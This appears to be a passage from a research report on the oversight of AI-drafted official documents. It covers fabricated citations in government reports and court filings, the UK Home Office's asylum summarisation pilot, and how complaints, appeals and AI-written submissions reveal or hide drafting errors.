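Australia's employment department (DEWR) paid the consulting firm Deloitte to review an IT system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, read the published report in 2025 and found more than a dozen invented points that it attributed to his colleagues, as Accounting Times reported. He alerted journalists, one of whom sent DEWR an enquiry listing works that the report credited to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. DEWR has since released the enquiry. Deloitte's corrected version dropped more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). The original also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Fortune (2025) reported that Deloitte would refund part of its fee of about US$290,000.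 The government held that Deloitte's recommendations still stood, according to The Nightly's *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte’s government-funded report written with AI*.

In November 2025, The Independent, a Canadian news outlet, reported fake citations in a 526-page healthcare report that Deloitte had written for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador. Deloitte corrected and reissued the report, according to iAfrica, which does not say how many citations were false. The Canadian government has since required bidders for contracts to disclose how they intend to use AI.

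The European case concerns ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German public university, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of its 2025 threat reports were wrong. iAfrica reports that ENISA admitted that two such reports contained AI-hallucinated sources. George (2026), in *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, more cautiously describes the faulty references as "AI-generated or otherwise erroneous", and notes that ENISA corrected some of the links in a revised version.

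### What these cases leave out

Every one of these scandals started with faulty references in a document that anyone could read. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes a more recent scandal, in which a US federal judge found nonexistent citations behind a health-department policy.

Fabricated citations may not be the most common drafting error. They are the easiest error for a stranger to prove, so they would dominate the news even if omissions were ten times as frequent. The counts also can't serve as error rates for official documents, because journalists and academics chose which documents to check. About 9% of the references in the South African draft were false, as were just over 1% of those in the MAHA report, but both figures are minimums, and nobody knows how many official reports contain no false references.

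The Australian report concerned a system that can stop people's welfare payments, but an academic who knew his colleagues' publications caught the errors. A welfare recipient could have read the same footnotes without suspecting anything. In South Africa and the United States, too, the people who found the errors were mainly journalists and campaigners. Such outsiders extend fire-alarm oversight well beyond the affected parties, but only to documents they can read and find interesting, so they will not check the legal citations in one tenant's refusal letter.

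Fabricated citations may also be most common where the fewest readers would recognise them. George cites a 2025 experiment in *JMIR Mental Health* in which GPT-4o invented about one in five of its citations and did worse on specialised topics than on well-known ones. Newer models may invent fewer, but if the difference between topics persists, an obscure technical annex will contain more false sources than a press summary and have fewer readers who might notice them.

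Agencies can also check for fabricated citations before they publish, as South Africa's Home Affairs department plans to do. This is worthwhile, but it removes the errors that outsiders catch most easily and may leave others untouched. Scandals would then become rarer even if officials misstated sources and left out evidence as often as before. (The section on court filings covers how well software detects each kind of citation error.)

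The South African, American and Australian governments all responded at first that the false references made no difference to the substance. That may be true, because a claim can have other support. But if officials can delete a source and keep the claim it supported, the source may never have been their reason for the claim. The public cannot tell whether the author had better evidence but did not cite it, or decided on the claim first and then asked a tool for references.

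### Asylum summaries that applicants do not see

The best evidence on hidden documents comes from the UK Home Office. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to condense interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary for the official who decides the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. In the first, 60 officials used the tool and 15 did not, and in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both pilots, officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without.

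Technical specialists checked every summary for accuracy before any official used it. They withdrew the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information, and those cases went ahead in the ordinary way. No applicant's complaint played any part in finding these errors. The 9% includes only summaries in which the specialists caught a problem. It is not a rate of wrong decisions, because the Home Office does not separate false statements from omissions or estimate how many of the errors were material.

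Applicants could hardly have found these errors. The Home Office does not tell them when it uses the tools in their cases, according to SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system*. An applicant who loses can dispute the reasons for the decision, but she does not get to compare the summary with what she told the interviewer. EIN, an immigration-law website, reports a legal opinion stressing that the tools do more than index the evidence, because they write new text for the decision-maker to consider. The campaign group Open Rights Group, which published the opinion, thinks it could help applicants challenge decisions, but an applicant would first have to find out or guess that an official had used a tool in her case.

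The Home Office can reasonably reply that the summary is only an aid. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, states that officials must read all the evidence before they decide a claim. An official who does this carefully has a good chance of noticing that the summary left something out. But officials with the tool spent on average 23 minutes less reviewing a transcript, a 32% reduction. They may have saved some of this time by skimming the transcript or not rereading it, and could then miss an answer that the summary left out. The summaries also gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. References would help an official verify what a summary contains, but would not lead her to an answer that it leaves out.

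The pilot's results on decision quality are encouraging but limited. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups, found similar proportions acceptable, and traced none of the failures to the tool. However, the specialists had already withdrawn the worst summaries, so this result applies to the tool combined with a full human check of its output. None of the officials interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decision, but this is weak evidence about omissions, since officials cannot report being influenced by an omission they did not notice. Among users of the summaries that passed the check, 23% were not fully confident in the information, which would be only six people if the figure comes from the pilot's 26 usable survey responses.

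The pilot also could not rule out patterns of error across groups. Results for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between officials with and without the tool, but the Home Office acknowledges that it had too few cases to test every characteristic. If a hypothetical tool fails on 9% of interviews regardless of nationality, a group of 20 applicants will still have four or more failures about one time in ten by chance. An overseer who saw four failures among 20 speakers of one language could not tell whether the tool was worse for them. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) also raises the question of how the errors were distributed by nationality and language, which individual applicants cannot answer from their own cases.

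The tool entered operational use in April 2026. Asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from officials, Norris pointed to regular quality checks on interviews and decisions, and wrote that the department was still setting out how officials would report faults in the summaries. He did not mention any continuing check of each summary before use. If the specialists' check has ended and the tool still performs as it did in the pilot, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries would reach an official with an error that specialists would previously have caught.

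The public knows that the tool makes mistakes. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reports that the campaign group Foxglove used a freedom-of-information request to obtain official documents containing the 9% figure, then passed them to a newspaper. Campaigners and members of parliament can therefore press for changes to the tool, but an applicant cannot learn from a general error rate whether her own summary was wrong.

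### Whether people know their own case best

Complaints have an advantage over inspection when a letter gets a fact about the reader's own case wrong, because affected people know their own lives better than any inspector does. An inspector who checks a letter against a file will miss a wrong income if the file has the same wrong figure, but the tenant will see it immediately. But the letter has to state the fact in a form that she can recognise. She could spot the error if the letter said "your household income is $2,400 a month", but not if it said only "your household income exceeds the limit".

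Personal knowledge helps people much less in checking citations. A tenant can search for a housing judgment cited in a letter, or ask an adviser about it, but anyone else with the letter could do the same.

Knowing their own case helps affected people detect an omission only when they supplied the missing evidence. The asylum applicant knows that she mentioned the searches of her brother's house. If a detailed refusal never refers to them, she can object, and her objection may succeed. But she can't tell whether the official disbelieved her, thought the searches unimportant or never read about them, and each would call for a different argument. If the official missed a government report confirming that such searches were common, she may not know the report exists.

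A recipient who notices an error in her favour may not report it. She cannot detect a pattern across thousands of cases from her own, and perhaps only the person who made the decision knows the real reason for it. Relying on recipients to report errors therefore fails for these types of error, and for most omissions.

This matters for any overseer who uses complaints to judge a drafting tool. Suppose an office makes 5,000 errors a year, of which 2,000 are wrong facts about people's own cases and 3,000 are harder to see. If people notice 80% of the wrong facts and 10% of the rest, they notice 1,900 errors, and v is 0.38. The office then adopts a tool that copies incomes and dates more reliably but leaves out more evidence. Wrong facts fall to 1,000 and the other errors rise to 4,000. People now notice only 1,200 errors, and v falls to 0.24. If they complain as readily as before, the office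 will receive more than a third fewer sound complaints while making as many errors as before.

An office could raise v by sending people the documents its officials relied on. If the asylum applicant received the AI-written summary with time to correct it before the decision, she could point out the missing searches. The Home Office could do this without changing the tool, although translation and extra correspondence would use some of the 23 minutes the tool saves.

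## Who complains, and what changes when complaints are cheap to write

A person who notices an error in a decision still has to hold somebody responsible for it and then complain. Decades before AI drafting, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divided the path from injury to dispute into three stages. In naming, a person realises that something has harmed her. In blaming, she decides that somebody else is at fault. In claiming, she complains to whoever she blames and asks for a remedy. Many people don't complete all three stages. In the formula for complaints, naming corresponds roughly to v, while blaming and claiming are part of c.

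### From injury to complaint

AI drafting could discourage naming, because fluent reasons may suggest careful thought. A tenant who receives a curt form letter might wonder whether anyone read her application. If she receives three polished paragraphs that mention her street and her job, she may assume that somebody did. This is conjecture, and the opposite could happen, since three paragraphs give her more statements to check against her records. An office could test this by sending some applicants short letters and others long ones, then checking a sample from each group for errors that nobody queried.

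Whether an applicant blames the office for a refusal depends on what she knows about how it reached its decision. She may put the refusal down to bad luck or to her own mistakes on the form. She might blame the office if she knew that an AI tool had drafted the letter and that the official who signed it had no time to read it. Where the law restricts automated decisions, the use of AI may itself be a ground of complaint, but she can't raise it if nobody tells her that AI was used.

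Surveys have measured this kind of silence among lawyers, but not among officials. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers embracing AI but leaving clients in the dark* (2026) reports a survey by Clio, a legal software company, of more than 500 legal professionals and 500 members of the public in the UK and Ireland. 89% of the lawyers used AI, but only 7% of clients recalled their lawyer volunteering that AI had played a part in their case. Timing may explain some of that gap, because 70% of the lawyers had adopted the tools within the past year and some clients' cases may be older than that. The survey did not test whether silence prevented any complaints. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, has received very few complaints about firms' use of AI, according to Financial Institutions News. Customers may not know that firms use AI, or it may have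 done them little harm.

Researchers have measured an effect at the claiming stage, but it comes from complainants using AI themselves. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion by language models, describes Shin and Kim's study of a public dataset of consumer complaints. The study found that complaints that were probably AI-written increased steeply after the release of ChatGPT.

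### How often people appeal

US health insurance gives some idea of how often people challenge refusals. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that the federal government pays to cover older and disabled people. They often require doctors to get approval before giving a treatment, which is called prior authorisation. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers refused 4.1 million requests that year, wholly or in part. Only 11.5% of those refusals led to an appeal, but insurers at least partly reversed their decision in 80.7% of the appeals. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, so appeals changed roughly 9% of all refusals.

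Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. It refused 72,029 requests in the 2022 fiscal year, the latest for which KFF gives appeal figures. Appeals reversed 1,323 of those refusals, or under 2%.

| Programme and service | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% |
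| Traditional Medicare, 2022, all services | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| – Ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |
| – Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| – Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% |

KFF mentions that insurers use AI to review requests, but its figures do not show which of these decisions, if any, were AI-drafted. In January 2026 the government began testing AI and similar technology for prior authorisation of selected services in six states, so later appeal figures might allow a comparison.

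The 11.5% appeal rate also differs from c, the share of people who complain after noticing a real error, because it is a share of all refusals, including sound ones that nobody had reason to appeal. If most refusals were sound, a much larger share of wrongly refused patients may have appealed.

### Why appeals do not reveal the error rate

Patients and doctors choose which refusals to appeal, and presumably choose the ones they expect to win, so we can't conclude from the 80.7% that insurers were wrong in four out of five refusals.

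Two insurers could each refuse 1,000 requests, receive 100 appeals and correctly reverse 80 refusals. At the first, nearly everyone with a good case appeals, so only 20 of the 900 unappealed refusals are wrong. At the second, few patients know they can appeal, and 600 of the 900 are wrong. Their appeal statistics are identical, but 10% of the first insurer's refusals are wrong, compared with 68% of the second's.

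The real figures leave a similar range. About 3.6 million Medicare Advantage refusals went without an appeal in 2024. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if all of those were sound, to about 98%, if none were. It could even be below 9% because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked the necessary documents. In that case the insurer may have been right to refuse at first and right to approve later.

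An overseer can't correct for this by looking at how many people appeal. In traditional Medicare, people appealed refusals of medical equipment least often and won those appeals most often, as one would expect if only the strongest cases went forward. But among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51.0%). KFF considers Kaiser unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, but an overseer couldn't know in advance which pattern an office would follow.

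Success rates also depend on which complaints are counted. England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman investigated 4,335 complaints about councils in 2025–26 and upheld 3,707 of them, according to Local Government Lawyer. That is 86% of investigations but 17% of the 22,006 complaints it decided, because it closed most of them without a full investigation. Neither percentage measures how often councils get decisions wrong.

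### Who is missing

People who stay silent may differ from those who complain. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a nursing facility may be too ill to argue. A tenant who reads little English may miss the paragraph about appeals. Somebody on a low income may be unable to take a morning off to collect documents, or to pay a representative to do it. These reasons are plausible, but they do not show how many sound complaints each one prevents.

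*Call for overhaul of adult care complaints system* (Eichler, 2025), citing the local government ombudsman's annual review, reports that people in England who pay for their own social care make up around 23% of care users but make disproportionately few complaints. The people who don't complain are therefore not always the poorest. Those who pay for their own care may not know that the ombudsman accepts complaints about it, may be afraid of upsetting the people who look after them, or may receive better care. The ombudsman upheld 79% of its investigations into adult care, but this figure covers only people who complained, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

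Complaint records have the same limitation even when they include details about the complainants. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) uses 687,241 complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, with postal codes that allow comparisons by education and urbanisation. Such data can show whether people in less educated areas use AI to write their complaints, but not how many of their neighbours had a grievance and did not complain.

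AI could help some people complain who otherwise wouldn't. A&O Shearman's *UK FOS response to FCA on the long-term impact of AI* summarises a paper in which the Financial Ombudsman Service recognised that AI can help people organise complaints and overcome language barriers, especially vulnerable people who struggle to express themselves in writing. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* quotes its chief executive as saying that the tools "could be genuinely transformative" for many who cannot afford advice. The board oversees legal regulation in England and Wales, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the tools' benefits. It also warns that people who use an AI legal tool directly may lack the protections that a solicitor's clients have.

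### How much AI has added to the number of complaints

Several British complaint bodies have reported sharp increases, but it is difficult to tell how much of the growth is due to AI.

In March 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service expected new complaints to fall from 210,000 to 199,000 in the coming year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FOS 2026/27 Plans and Budget* (2026). It has since raised that forecast to 228,600 and is budgeting for 273,100 in 2027–28, according to LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman*. The service names AI as one of several likely causes, along with pressure on household budgets. Which?'s *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'* reports that in one of the service's samples, up to a third of recent complaints appeared to be AI-written or heavily AI-assisted. But these people might have complained without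 AI, so the sample doesn't show that AI increased the number of complaints.

The Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, received 14,259 new complaints in 2025–26, an increase of 37%. The number it accepted for resolution rose by only 16%, to 8,412, according to its *Rising demand highlights opportunities to improve legal services*. Research it published in October 2026 found signs of AI in 51% of a sample of complaint files, according to *AI-Generated Complaints* (2026), an article by the law firm Shakespeare Martineau. Chatbots that send people to the ombudsman too early or with the wrong kind of problem could explain why accepted complaints rose more slowly, but so could a delay between receiving complaints and accepting them. House purchases accounted for almost three-quarters of the increase in accepted complaints. AI tools are available to every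 client, so something specific to the housing market or to conveyancing firms probably explains much of that increase.

Complaints to the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman rose by 33% to 27,625 in 2025–26, and those about benefits and tax rose by 65%. The ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* attributes the rise to failing services and a loss of public confidence, and does not mention AI. In 2024–25 the ombudsman upheld 3,665 complaints after 4,441 detailed investigations, according to its *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*. In 2025–26, with a third more complaints, it upheld 3,707 after slightly fewer investigations. The comparison is rough because the two reports may count complaints differently, but the result resembles the invented office in which complaints multiplied while the number of corrections stayed the same. The extra complaints may have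 been weaker, or councils may have settled more of them first. The ombudsman found 20% more cases in which the council had already dealt with the complaint properly.

The public services ombudsman in Wales received a record 3,500 formal complaints in 2024–25, up 10%. Haines reports in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints* that the ombudsman's legal director blamed AI tools for some of them. The director said the tools misinformed people about the ombudsman's powers, so they complained to the ombudsman before raising the problem with the public body itself.

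Information requests are also increasing. They matter to oversight because they can uncover hidden errors, as Foxglove's request about the asylum summaries did. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information rights regulator, published guidance in May 2026 after staff who handle requests told it that AI was making requests more numerous and complex. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) gives no figures. Transport for London received a record 4,769 requests in 2025–26, but this was only 5% above its previous peak two years earlier, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. In *New ICO guidance* (2026), the campaign group mySociety, which runs a website for making such requests, says it is still unclear whether AI is directly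 causing the rise. Its caution seems right given these numbers.

In planning, AI's contribution is sometimes much clearer. The MJ, a local government magazine, reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to a single application in Manchester. Horton reports in *The Property Ombudsman’s view* that Westminster Council received detailed objections to the nightclub Heaven that appeared to come from residents but were false, and that police believed AI had written them.

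### Length and handling time

AI can make each complaint longer even if it adds few new ones. Deborah Evans, head of the association Lawyers in Local Government, estimates that complaints to councils used to average about two pages and that most are now ten times longer, UA.News reports. South Africa's National Financial Ombud used to decide whether to investigate after reading a paragraph or two, but now receives complaints of 150 or 200 pages, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*.

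Consumers are not the only ones who write at this length. The Financial Ombudsman Service has received submissions of about 200 pages, with multiple inaccuracies, from paid representatives who were replying to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. These representatives seek up to 30% of any compensation. At two minutes a page, reading one such reply takes nearly seven hours, before anybody checks whether the laws it cites exist. (Litigants who represent themselves cause courts similar trouble, which the section on court filings covers.)

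Longer submissions can also delay replies to the people who send them. According to mySociety, a British authority's 20-working-day deadline for answering starts again if it has to ask what a requester meant. The Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Using AI to help draft information requests* (2026) tells requesters that requests that appear to be AI-written can need extra clarification, which delays both sides.

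So far, published handling times do not show AI slowing complaint bodies down overall. The Legal Ombudsman resolved only 28% of its simplest complaints within 325 days in 2025–26, against a target of 80%, but that was up from 24% a year earlier, according to Legal Futures' *Legal Ombudsman*. The Welsh ombudsman's average investigation time also fell, to 53 weeks. Both bodies were slow for reasons that long predate chatbots, but they might have improved faster without AI-written complaints.

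### Whether AI-written complaints have more merit

Shin and Kim found that complainants whose text was probably AI-written received compensation in 56% of cases, compared with 37% for other complainants. This alone doesn't show that AI helped, because people who use it might have larger or better-documented grievances. But Shin and Kim also had ChatGPT rewrite real complaints, and participants rated the likelihood of compensation at 3.5 out of 7 on average for the rewritten versions, compared with 2.8 for the originals. Only the writing had changed, so better writing probably explains some of the difference in compensation rates.

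The head of South Africa's financial ombud, Reana Steyn, has the opposite impression. When a radio station asked how many complainants had improved their chances by using AI, she answered "none, as far as I am aware", according to *South Africa's Financial Ombudsman Warns Against AI-Generated Complaints Filled With False Citations*. She probably notices AI mainly when it produces 150 pages of invented case law, since her staff would have no reason to suspect that a complainant had used a chatbot to tidy up one clear page. The UK service found that some complainants in its sample made more coherent arguments with AI, while others used it so heavily or inaccurately that caseworkers spent a disproportionate amount of time checking, as Regulation Tomorrow reports.

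The results also differ because Shin and Kim studied complaints to companies. A bank can pay a customer to settle a complaint whether or not she is right, but an ombudsman has to decide whether the bank was wrong, so good writing should matter less.

By making a muddled letter readable, a chatbot can help a tenant with a good case and let the responder find the error sooner. But a tenant with no case can now send an equally readable letter. Horton, the chief property ombudsman, writes that AI can make a complaint look more formidable without making it more sound. Responders used to learn something from the effort behind a careful letter. If everyone can send one, responders will have to check the facts in more files. That may be fairer to people who write badly, since their effort never showed on the page, but it takes more staff time.

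### Ways to filter complaints

One response is to charge for complaints. Since April 2025, the Financial Ombudsman Service has charged paid representatives, though not consumers who complain for themselves. A representative pays £80 if the consumer wins and £260 if the firm does. Representatives brought 4,300 cases in July to September 2025, compared with about 37,100 in the same months of 2024, according to IFA Magazine's *Financial Ombudsman Service continues to see a fall in cases*. The remaining cases were more likely to succeed, and the share they withdrew or abandoned fell from over a third in 2024–25 to 19% in the first nine months of 2025–26. The charges were not the only cause, because a regulator had also paused the handling of many complaints about car loans.

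Some of the people those representatives would have served may have given up. Between the two quarters, complaints made directly by consumers rose by about 5,400, from 36,600 to 42,000, while represented cases fell by 32,800. Nobody knows how many of the missing complaints were sound. In its response to the *Financial Ombudsman Service (FOS) Annual Plans and Budget 2026/27 Consultation*, the consumer group Which? asked the ombudsman to monitor the effect on access to justice, particularly for the most vulnerable.

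The charges also discourage small claims more than weak ones. Suppose a representative takes 30% of any compensation and has no other costs. On a £1,000 claim, he nets £220 if he wins and loses £260 if he doesn't, so he needs a 54% chance of winning to break even. On a £5,000 claim, he needs only about a 15% chance. He will therefore turn away a customer with an even chance of recovering £1,000 but accept one with a one-in-five chance of recovering £5,000.

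The service also plans to check that a complaint is complete and within its powers before assigning it to an investigator. Mondaq's *FOS Confirms Next Phase Of Redress System Reforms* reports that cases take over three weeks longer to receive a first assessment if important information arrives late. Pilots were due to begin with fraud and scam cases in October 2026. The check should catch the premature complaints that chatbots encourage, but it may also stop people who are too ill or disorganised to gather their papers. The service can dismiss a case if the complainant has suffered no financial loss, material distress or material inconvenience. A benefits tribunal with the same rule could dismiss a complaint about a decision that reached the right result for an invented reason, even though that complaint might expose a fault in the drafting tool.

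Some ombudsmen are limiting the length of complaints or the number of attachments, according to UA.News. A limit saves reading time and probably improves many letters, but it is risky for someone whose case is complicated or who can't tell which of her 40 documents matters. One British MP's office has decided to ignore automated campaigns to concentrate on individual letters. That is sensible if the letters only repeat an opinion. But 500 identical letters might come from 500 people with the same error in their benefit decisions, and the repetition would then be the best evidence of a faulty tool. An office could read one letter from each group of identical letters and check a few of the senders' files.

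Rejecting complaints because AI wrote them is a poor way to screen them. Shakespeare Martineau warn that detection software is unreliable and may be unfair to multilingual, disabled or neurodivergent people, some of whom have the most to gain from writing help. Even a perfect detector would not show whether a complaint was true. Similarly, Stone King's *AI-generated Freedom of Information Act requests* explains that, under UK guidance, an information request is not invalid merely because AI helped to draft it.

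Responders can also use AI to read what AI has written. Planners in Cambridge tested PlanAI, a tool from the University of Liverpool, on 320 public submissions, and it summarised them in 16 minutes. Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes* compares this with more than 60 hours of staff time, but that total includes logging the submissions. Summarising alone took planners just over 18 hours, so the tool still saves a lot of time. As with the asylum summaries, though, it may leave out the one sentence that identifies the error. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a British government account of pilots with a similar tool, found that the tool was most valuable with clear governance, well-structured data and professional oversight.

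The local government ombudsman uses AI at an earlier point, in a virtual assistant that tells people how to complain and what the ombudsman can look at. Staff make every decision about a complaint. The assistant could prevent many premature complaints, but if it wrongly tells someone that her problem is out of scope, she may give up and leave no complaint for anyone to review.

An office that uses AI to rank complaints should check that the ranking depends on the facts of a complaint rather than how well it is written. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) describes how to build such a test. A language model edits a real complaint to add a specific, documented error by the bank, to make the problem the writer's own fault, or to multiply every sum of money by ten, while keeping the tone, length and spelling mistakes the same. A sound triage tool should change the complaint's rank when the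 error is added or the fault shifts. If correcting only the spelling changes the rank, the ranking depends partly on writing quality. The office should also read a random sample of the complaints it filtered out, to estimate how many valid ones it is turning away.

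## Fabricated citations in court filings

Complaints should work better in litigation than in almost any other setting. When a lawyer files a brief (a written argument to the court), the other side usually pays its own lawyer to look for weaknesses in it. Anyone with a legal database can look up the cases it cites. The opponent gains by reporting a false citation because it discredits whoever filed it. The judge has to rule on the dispute anyway, so she cannot easily ignore the complaint. In the formula for complaints, v, c and r should all be close to one.

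Court briefs are a good test of fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected people to complain, although a brief is not an AI-drafted decision because no official adopts it. If opposing lawyers, who are paid to check briefs, overlook fabricated citations, tenants will presumably miss more of them in letters refusing them, which nobody is paid to check.

### From a search to a sanction

An American case citation has several parts that a reader can check separately. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, gives the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the law reports abbreviated "F.2d", and the writer citing it relies on a passage on page 767. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the case in 1993.

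An opponent or a judge's law clerk checks the citation by typing its volume and page into a legal database. If the citation is false, the search finds nothing or brings up a different case. One citation in the study gave 995 F.2d 348 for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the case at that reference is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The opponent or clerk can then search for the parties' names, in case the writer only mistyped a digit.

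An opponent who still cannot find the cited case can tell the court. The judge then asks the lawyer who cited it for an explanation, often through an order to show cause, which requires the lawyer to argue why the court should not penalise him. After he answers, the judge decides what happened and what to do about it.

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023. Lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury had used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's online database *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the airline's lawyers and the court challenged the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel penalised two lawyers and their firm for the original error and for refusing to back down. He fined them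 $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

Some courts have also considered what happens to an argument when its source proves false. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, a "corrected" filing omitted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported. The court called this a coverup, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes an October 2025 opinion that let a defendant re-file a motion without its invented cases but not replace them with new authority or argument. The officials who corrected the MAHA report did roughly what that court forbade when they kept the claims and found other sources for them.

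### What Charlotin's database can and cannot count

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis, began the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on how often AI tools had misled courts. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded the early totals.

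| Date | Cases listed | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | eDiscovery Today |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | eDiscovery Today |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert |

New cases appear to have become rarer, although the running total keeps growing. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first weeks of the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools.

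The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some decisions reach the database late. Between 10 October and 23 November the total grew by 150, but at most 117 of those decisions were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older. The third-quarter figure may therefore still rise. Judges may also have become less inclined to write about a problem they have seen many times.

A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, the court discusses it more than in passing, and he learns of the decision through referrals or searches. The court must normally have found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material, though he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. Entries include warnings as well as fines, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. It also omits any citation that a lawyer quietly withdrew before the court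 mentioned it.

The database therefore can't show how many false citations went unnoticed. If every affected filing that courts caught entered the database, its 2,334 entries would imply about 260 missed filings if courts caught nine in ten, and about 21,000 if they caught one in ten. One entry shows that a court can leave false citations unidentified. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a Kansas court warned a plaintiff who had no lawyer but did not establish whether his brief contained invented material. Charlotin's own checking software found at least two fabrications in it.

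Charlotin doubts that the problem is large. "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. His total is small beside the 633,000 civil cases pending in US federal courts in 2025 (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*), but it includes only the false citations that courts noticed. Lee, a barrister who tracks British cases, is more concerned in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). He knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to have largely solved the problem by now. In October 2026 his list, which includes suspected and disputed cases, reached 100 entries.

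### Who gets caught

Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, used the database to study 114 cases involving American lawyers. In each case, the court or the opponent had identified errors that AI was known or suspected to have caused. The court orders dated from June 2023 to early October 2025. Of the 129 law firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT. One lawyer appeared in four cases within 30 days.

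Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if every firm were equally careful. Their share of the cases therefore doesn't by itself show that they are more careless. Pfefferkorn does point out that they are often short of time and support staff, which makes errors more likely.

Lawyers who practise alone may also be easier to catch. Suppose one sues an insurer, and the insurer's large law firm has a junior lawyer look up every case in his brief. The solo lawyer may not have time to do the same for the firm's brief. If each brief contains one invented case, only the solo lawyer's is likely to enter the database.

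This bias could be stronger for people who represent themselves. A professional often reads their filings, but they may have no access to a commercial legal database to check the other side's. By Vaquill's count, they account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in October 2026, while 587 involve lawyers. Lee places 64% of the British entries in the same category. People without lawyers probably also file more false citations, because they are less able to check what a chatbot gives them.

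Government lawyers need checking too. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that Hala Jarbou, a federal judge in Michigan, questioned a Justice Department lawyer that year about an appeals-court case that did not exist. She wrote that AI had probably produced the citation. A tenant without a lawyer who faced a similar citation in a government brief about her benefits might assume the case was real, and the judge would be the only other person likely to look it up.

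### Whether the opponent or the court notices

Charlotin's database has no column for who spotted each error, and Pfefferkorn does not divide the 114 cases that way. In individual cases, opponents sometimes report the errors, as the theory of fire-alarm oversight predicts, and sometimes don't.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, opposing counsel reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with invented quotations, according to the New York State Bar Association article *Beyond the Mirage*. The lawyer responsible then filed more false citations in a new brief and in response to the order to show cause. An opponent also reported the problem in *LeTennier*, reportedly the first New York state appeal to address penalties for misusing generative AI.

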